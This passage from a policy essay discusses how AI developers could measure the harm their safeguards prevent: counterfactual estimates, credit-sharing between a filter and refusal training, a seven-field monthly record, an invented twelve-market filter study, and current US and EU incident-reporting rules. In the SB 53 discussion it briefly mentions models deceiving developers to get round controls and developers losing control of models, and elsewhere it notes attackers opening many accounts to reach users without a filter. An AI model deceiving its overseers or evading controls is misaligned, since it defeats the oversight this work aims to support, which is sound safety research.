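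### Blocked attempts and averted disasters

A count of blocked requests proves that a filter is active and that people send requests it considers dangerous. To estimate the harm prevented, a developer needs three more numbers:

attacks prevented = people blocked × share who meant harm × (chance of success with the answer − chance of success without it).

Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests from 500 people. Most are students, novelists or people testing the filter, but 10 (2 percent) mean harm. Each of those 10 would have a 1 percent chance of a successful attack with the answer and a 0.6 percent chance without it, because they can look elsewhere. The filter then prevents 10 × 0.004, or 0.04, attacks on average.

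Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret. The count rises when more people attempt misuse or when the developer makes the filter more sensitive. A filter known to be effective may block very little because people have stopped trying.

Investigators can instead trace a single averted disaster, such as one that Umpleby outlines. In the spring of 1999, engineers learned that monitoring systems at Russian and Ukrainian nuclear reactors had Y2K faults. Without repairs, operators would have had to shut the reactors down. A reactor core stays hot for months after a shutdown and needs electricity for cooling, but the countries' other power plants could not supply both the reactors and the population. Russia's policy was to supply the reactors first, so the likely result was a winter power shortage rather than a meltdown. American and European organisations helped repair the essential equipment.

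If the records confirm each step, this is good evidence that particular repairs prevented a particular harm, and no comparison country is needed. An investigator would still have to ask whether operators could have monitored the reactors another way. We also can't tell from one case how often repairs mattered, especially since people tend to remember and retell the most dramatic examples.

### When several safeguards would each have been enough

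Sometimes a model is trained to refuse a dangerous request, and a filter would block the answer even if the model didn't refuse. Removing either safeguard alone changes nothing, so each gets zero credit by the usual definition, even though removing both would allow the harm.

In a less extreme invented example, a chatbot with no safeguards gives 100 dangerous answers a month.

| Safeguards | Dangerous answers |
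|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Filter only | 10 |
| Training only | 20 |
| Both | 5 |

Together, the filter and the training prevent 95 dangerous answers. Removing the filter from the complete system adds 15 and removing the training adds 5, so crediting each safeguard with the answers its removal adds leaves 75 of the 95 unassigned. Crediting each with what it prevents on its own gives the filter 90 and the training 80, a total of 170, far more than the 95 prevented.

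A common solution is the Shapley value, which averages what each safeguard adds over every order in which the developer could have introduced them. The filter prevents 90 answers if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its share is 52.5. The training's share is the average of 80 and 5, or 42.5, and the two shares add up to the 95 answers that the safeguards prevent together. To calculate the shares, the developer must test every combination of safeguards, which means 4 tests for two safeguards but 1,024 for ten.

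The shares are a fair way to divide praise or a budget between two teams, but a poor guide to whether to drop the filter. That decision should depend on the 15 answers a month that the filter prevents while the training works, adjusted for the chance that the training fails. If attackers completely defeat the training in one month out of ten, the filter prevents 90 answers in that month and 15 in each of the others, or 22.5 a month on average.

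A model's limited capability complicates the division of credit in the same way. A filter gets no credit for preventing attacks that the model is too weak to help with, but it could get nearly all the credit a year later, once the developer has released a more capable model.

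## Records AI developers would need to keep

Researchers could have corrected many errors in the seven cases if someone had recorded a few more figures at the time. England had no national count of line infections while its hospitals waited to join the programme, and Zoox does not disclose how far its cars drive. AI developers are better placed because their systems can log almost everything that users and models do. To make comparisons possible, they would have to turn those logs into a record with the same entries every month, and preferably the same ones at every developer.

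### The minimum record

Seven fields would cover most of the errors in the earlier cases. The developer would fill them in monthly for each region.

| Field | What the developer writes down | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard changes | What changed, on what date, in which model version and region | Wrong start dates; giving a safeguard credit for a new model |
| Reason for adoption | Why the developer acted there and then, such as an incident, a law or a draw by lot | Selection, especially adoption after a spike |
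| Use | Conversations, or hours of agent work, by region and user group | Growth in use; a change in who the users are |
| Harms and near misses | Separate counts under a written definition | Changing definitions; too few harms to compare |
| Detection effort | Hours of review, and the share of planted test cases that reviewers find | Counts that change because people search more or less |
| Blocks | Attempts blocked, the number of people behind them, and the share blocked wrongly | Credit for a safeguard that is not working; ignoring its cost to users |
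| Copied safeguards | What the developer took from others or passed on to them, with dates | Spillover |

Records of safeguard changes should include removals, adjustments and faults as well as launches. One of Anthropic's classifiers had a gap for eleven months, and a record of launches alone would have listed it as working throughout. When a developer discovers a fault late, it can add the fault's dates to the record and keep the original entry.

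Before a developer knows the result of a safety measure, it should write down why it adopted the measure. The reason may be embarrassing, such as calls from several newspapers, but researchers can tell from it that the figures before the change may have been unusually bad.

Definitions have to change occasionally because people invent new kinds of misuse. When a definition changes, reviewers can apply the old and new versions to the same sample of conversations. If they count 60 incidents under the old definition and 45 under the new one, a researcher can multiply earlier counts by 0.75 to make them roughly comparable with later ones.

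Hours of review are easy to log but do not show how many incidents reviewers miss. To estimate that, staff can plant test conversations among the real ones and see what share the reviewers find. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the test conversations cover real misuse, since reviewers may be worse at spotting kinds that nobody thought to plant.

Developers need to count the people blocked as well as the requests, because one person may rephrase a refused request twenty times. Reviewers can estimate the share of blocks that were wrongful by checking a random sample. User appeals are a poor substitute because many people who are wrongly refused give up.

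In this invented example, the entries for one month cover a market with a new filter and a market without it:

| Field | Market 3, May | Market 9, May |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard changes | Filter on since 1 April; same model version since January | No filter; same model version since January |
| Reason for adoption | Drawn by lot | Not drawn |
| Use | 1 million conversations, 80% by private users | 1 million conversations, 80% by private users |
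| Harms and near misses | 1 harm, 29 near misses | 0 harms, 45 near misses |
| Detection effort | 50 hours; 120 of 200 test cases found | 50 hours; 120 of 200 test cases found |
| Blocks by the filter | 330 requests from 140 people, about 300 blocked wrongly | None |
| Copied safeguards | None | None |

A near miss here is a dangerous answer that reached a user but led to no known harm.

### Twelve markets and one filter

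The two markets are from a hypothetical study of a chatbot that has a million conversations a month in each of twelve markets. The developer switches on the filter in six of them on 1 April and compares the three months before with the three months after. "Incidents" includes both harms and near misses.

| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Six markets with the filter | 900 incidents (50 per million) | 540 incidents (30 per million) |
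| Six markets without it | 900 incidents (50 per million) | 810 incidents (45 per million) |

Both groups started at 50 incidents per million conversations, so the expected rate without the filter is 45, whether the researcher assumes the two rates would have fallen by the same amount or by the same percentage. The researcher therefore credits the filter with preventing 15 incidents per million conversations, a third of the expected rate, or 270 incidents in all.

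If incidents happen independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is 23 to 42 percent. It should be wider, because users in one market may share the same trick. Choosing the markets at random allows a check that does not assume independence. There are 924 ways to choose six markets out of twelve, so if the filter had no effect, the chance that the six markets with the filter would also have the six largest falls is 1 in 924.

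The answer can be badly wrong if a single field is missing. Each row of this table is a different version of the story.

| Missing field | What happened | Answer without the field | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The filter really started on 1 May | A third lower | Half lower |
| Model version | The six markets also got a new model, which by itself cuts incidents by 20% | A third lower | A sixth lower |
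| Region | Nothing unusual | A quarter lower | A third lower |
| Reason for adoption | The developer chose the six markets because incidents had just jumped from 33 to 50 per million | A third lower | No effect |
| Number of conversations | Use doubled in the six markets | A third higher | A third lower |
| User group | Private users' share of conversations in the six markets fell from 80% to 47% | A third lower | No effect |
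| Definition | Staff in the six markets stopped counting a third of the incidents they used to count | A third lower | No effect |
| Detection effort | Staff in the six markets found 40% of incidents instead of 60% | A third lower | No effect |
| Blocked attempts | A fault left the filter off | A third lower | No effect |
| Copied safeguards | The other six markets copied part of the filter, and would otherwise have stayed at 50 | A third lower | 40% lower |

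If the date is wrong, the researcher mixes a month without the filter into the results. The rate was 45 in April and fell to 22.5 in May and June because the filter halved it. The average over the three months is 30. If the region is missing, the researcher can only compare all twelve markets before and after the filter was turned on, and sees a fall from 50 to 37.5.

In the row about the reason for adoption, the six markets would have returned to 33 per million without a filter. A further fall of a tenth, as in the other markets, brings them to 30. In the row about detection, 50 recorded incidents at 60 percent detection means about 83 real ones, and 30 at 40 percent detection means 75, which is also a fall of a tenth.

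In the row about user groups, the assumption is that private users started with 60 incidents per million conversations and business users with 10, and that both rates fell by a tenth everywhere. The six markets would then reach 30 simply because more of their conversations came from businesses.

All ten versions have the same four quarterly rates as the original study. No statistical method could tell them apart from those rates alone.

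Developers would also need to record near misses, because serious harms alone may be too few to show whether a safety measure worked. Suppose the developer had counted only serious harms, and found 9 in each group before the change, then 5 with the filter and 8 without. The estimated reduction would be 38 percent, but the confidence interval would run from an 85 percent reduction to more than a doubling. The developer would still need to count harms separately, in case the filter mostly prevents near misses that would never have hurt anybody.

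The count of blocks also lets a researcher weigh the incidents prevented against the legitimate requests refused. If the filter blocked 6,000 requests in the three months and 5,400 of them were harmless, it refused 20 legitimate requests for each of the 270 incidents it prevented. The other 600 blocks are enough to account for those 270 incidents. If there had been only 100 such blocks, the researcher would have to ask whether the filter had discouraged people from trying or whether something else had caused the fall in incidents.

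### What current rules collect

No current rule in Europe or the United States would require developers to keep the records needed for the twelve-market study. The main rules deal with safety policies and individual serious incidents.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Reports of single incidents | Routine data on use | Safeguard changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The Act is law; the Code is voluntary | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | None in the incident rules | Corrective action after an incident |
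| California's SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | None | Changes to the published safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | None so far | Changes to the published safety framework |
| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | None among the dated commitments | None among the dated commitments | A roadmap for technical controls |

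Reports of individual incidents alert authorities to problems and may help them respond, but they are a poor basis for comparison because nobody files one when nothing goes wrong. A market with a million conversations and no incidents would not appear in these reports, although it may be the best evidence that a safeguard works. American crash reports have the same gap, and researchers could calculate Waymo's crash rate only because the company also publishes its mileage.

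California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage;
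- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

None of the near misses in the twelve markets would count, and even the break-in at Hugging Face may not have counted. Soon after it became public, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the first three kinds did not apply and that the fourth was doubtful. It was unclear whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company, and with no injuries and limited financial loss, it was hard to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They argue that a law should not require such a finding before the report, since people usually need the report's information to make the finding.

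California's reporting form covers the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not require the model version, the safeguards in force or the amount of use. Developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through a state portal, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

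From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. CalMatters (2025) notes that anonymising will hide which models were involved. It will also prevent anyone from comparing developers or tracking one unnamed developer from year to year.

SB 53 is more useful for the first two fields of the record. Large developers, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a safety framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A researcher can therefore date a policy change, but can't tell when a filter started in one country. Developers must also publish a report with each new model. The report covers the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not how many people use it.

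New York copied most of this from California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes its 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four items on its reporting form and exempts the reports from public-records requests. The state's first anonymised summary is due in 2028. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state opened registration for large developers before the January deadline.

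New York's law lets the new office that administers it issue regulations with "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could perhaps use this power, without waiting for the legislature, to require monthly figures on use and detection, which could greatly help comparisons.

Europe collects more information about each incident. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code of Practice, developers that sign it must report the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action. They must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and public databases, and give users a way to report them. This should make developers' efforts to detect incidents somewhat more even.

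The Code also sets a lower threshold for reporting incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, lists violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment among the incidents that developers must report under the Code. Under the Act, enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models was scheduled to begin in August 2026.

Records of corrective actions, however, cover only safeguards that a developer adopted after an incident, so a researcher who relied on them would give safeguards too much credit. Reports of safeguards adopted without a preceding incident would be more valuable, but no one is required to file them.

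In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines that followed in December. By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

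An audit can show that a company has the controls it promised and that its staff use them. It does not measure how much harm the controls prevent unless the auditor also has counts of harm and use. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation, according to CSIS, but California and New York only require developers to disclose how much they involved outsiders.

Some developers publish more than they have to. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic gave figures for banned accounts and processed appeals, and that OpenAI regularly described malicious operations it had disrupted. These disclosures could go in the field for blocks, but they are hard to interpret without the number of conversations in each country.

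### Staggering safeguards on purpose

Besides keeping good records, a developer can introduce a safety measure in a way that makes its effect easier to measure. If it cannot launch a filter everywhere on the same day, it can choose at random which markets get it first, as in a phased introduction at hospitals. This removes selection bias, because neither last month's incidents nor an energetic local manager affects the order. Randomising does not reduce safety when translation or staffing would have delayed some markets anyway.

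When a developer could launch a safety measure everywhere at once, delaying it in some markets allows incidents that it would have prevented. In the invented study, the six waiting markets had about 270 more incidents over three months than they would have had with the filter. The developer could have tested the filter on a much smaller group by switching it on in all twelve markets but leaving a random 4 percent of users without it for three months. At 45 incidents per million conversations instead of 30, that group would have had about 22 extra incidents in 1.44 million conversations. The comparison would still have had roughly an 85 percent chance of detecting the difference, if incidents were independent.

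Small groups also have weaknesses. Users talk to each other, so someone with the filter may learn from someone without it which requests still work. Attackers can also open many accounts to find one without the filter. If 4 percent of accounts lack it, a person who opens 25 has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.96²⁵). Comparing whole markets is more expensive, but it can show what happens when everyone around an attacker faces the same filter.

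Medical researchers generally consider it acceptable to assign a treatment at random while informed people are unsure whether it is better than the alternative. By this standard, testing many AI safeguards this way is defensible, because safeguards can also do harm. For example, a filter that refuses every conversation about suicide may turn away people who need help. A developer that doesn't know whether the filter does more good than harm is not clearly mistreating the users who have to wait for it.

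It is wrong to withhold a safety measure from some users when a single failure could be catastrophic. For example, no developer should leave 4 percent of users without a filter for instructions on biological weapons. If no one in that group carried out an attack, the developer would learn almost nothing. An attack would be informative, but it could kill thousands of people.

Withholding a safeguard from some people to measure its effect is also wrong when good evidence already shows that it works and the developer could give it to everybody. Victims who are not users deserve particular weight. A woman whose colleague asks a chatbot to turn her photograph into a nude image has not agreed to any terms of service and cannot leave the experiment. Where children are at risk or the law requires a safeguard, the developer should launch it everywhere at once.

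In those cases, the developer can still replay stored requests through the model with and without the filter, in a sealed environment where nobody receives the answers. It can also randomise between two versions that it believes to be equally safe, or give some users an extra safeguard on top of the full set. Running the new filter silently, so that it flags dangerous requests without blocking them, would not solve the problem, because the developer would know about the requests as they arrived and still let them through.

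Where withholding a safety measure is acceptable, someone outside the product team should approve the plan and be able to stop it. The plan should state in advance how long the delay will last and what difference in outcomes would end it early. Otherwise, an understaffed team could call any slow launch an experiment.

### Objections to keeping the record

**Privacy.** Most comparisons need monthly totals, which contain no conversations. But small totals can identify people, such as two teenagers with a particular kind of incident in a small country. The developer can publish "fewer than five" and give the exact number only to an authorised researcher. The conflict with privacy is harder to resolve for users' ages and stored conversations. A developer has to know users' ages to separate children from adults. OpenAI did not know them when Italy blocked ChatGPT. A developer also has to keep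 some conversations, which users may want deleted, to apply a new definition to old incidents. It could keep a small random sample under strict access rules and delete it after a fixed time, though this limits how far back anybody can reclassify incidents.

Keeping the totals themselves for longer is much less intrusive, and more years of data can change the result. The first analysis of American breach laws found no effect, but adding three more years of data revealed one. The Code of Practice requires developers to keep incident documents for at least five years.

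**Trade secrets.** Competitors would like to know how many conversations a company has in Brazil, or how many come from banks. A developer could delay publication by a year, or publish rates and confidence intervals without the totals behind them. SB 53 offers a partial model. It lets developers remove trade secrets from published documents, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. Applying the same rules to the seven fields would let an auditor check figures that competitors never see.

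**Legal liability** is the most serious obstacle, because a candid record could help somebody sue the company that kept it. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026) notes that incident reports and risk assessments may serve as evidence in negligence cases. A log of users who went without a filter would be especially awkward. The exemption from public-records requests keeps a report away from journalists but does not by itself stop a court from ordering a developer to produce its own copy.

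A 1998 US law protected companies that shared Y2K information in good faith. A similar law for AI could prevent claimants from using a company's submitted record as proof of fault, while still letting them sue over the harm using other evidence. It should not protect false entries, such as Cruise's report, which omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. It could also confirm that developers may pool their figures without breaking antitrust law, as the 1998 law did for Y2K information.

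Critics could fairly object that fear of lawsuits makes companies careful, and that any protection weakens it. Whether that objection holds depends on how narrow the protection is. A company that hurts somebody should face the same claim whether or not it kept good records. Protecting only the submission would remove a reason developers now have to avoid looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty begins only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and no rule sets how thorough the assessment must be, the company has an incentive to do it badly or not at all.

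A live table of safeguards by region would show attackers which regions are less protected. The developer should publish the regions and dates only after the launch is complete, and describe the filter in general terms. Whoever holds the unpublished data also becomes a target, so it is safer for the central record to contain counts and dates and for the developer to keep examples of successful attacks.

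Keeping these records costs money because staff have to read conversations. Reviewers reading at random would find one incident in every 20,000 conversations, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones first. If it flags one conversation in 1,000, reviewers would have 36,000 to read from the twelve markets in three months. At two minutes each, that is 1,200 hours of work, or two to three full-time reviewers. Staff would also have to read some unflagged conversations and plant test cases. This is a small expense for a company with over $500 million in revenue, but it could be a heavy one for a start-up, which might report only safeguard changes, usage and serious harms.

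Arnold and Llerena cite the argument, made by METR among others, that reporting on a fixed schedule saves time compared with reporting around each release and removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch.

### Who should hold the data

Developers have to keep the detailed logs because nobody else can. Comparisons also need someone who receives the same data fields from every developer and has no product to defend.

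State regulators are the obvious candidates to collect these records, but each receives only what its own law covers. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. States would not have to build a secure system, but the reports would still lack data on use. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting the sharing of what developers say about internal use, and argue that the federal government is better placed to handle national security risks. They also note that the EU AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement.

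An independent body could classify every developer's incidents in the same way, which separate regulators cannot easily do. England's health service moved in this direction when hospitals began to submit every positive blood test and a central system applied the definitions. Developers could likewise submit all flagged cases, with personal details removed, and let one team decide which are incidents. The body would still depend on each developer to flag cases equally well, so it should also supply the planted test conversations.

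The body that collects these records should replace developers' names with permanent codes rather than merge their figures. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, which would encourage candour, but researchers could not use industry-wide totals to compare developers. With codes, a researcher could see that Developer 4 added a filter in March and Developer 2 did not. Because there are so few frontier developers, an informed reader would soon guess who Developer 4 is, so only approved researchers should see the coded data until it is old enough to publish.

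Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's, could check whether the record is true. They could confirm that a filter was on at the times recorded and watch how reviewers treat borderline cases. Their presence may also prompt the developer to search more thoroughly. Anthropic found the fourth of its break-ins while preparing material for METR. But evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to annoy it, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report. The agreement should let evaluators report any missing or altered entry in the seven fields to the independent body without the developer's consent.

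Evaluators at a single company cannot make the comparison alone, and teams at two companies may count differently, so they would need the same written definitions and shared test cases. Each team should also occasionally classify a sample from the other company without knowing where it came from.

The accord gives six companies an early chance to try this. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could ask each company for the same fields. The companies could include the record in the control standards due at the end of January. Their new auditors could then check twenty randomly chosen entries against the logs, starting with the dates each safeguard was switched on.
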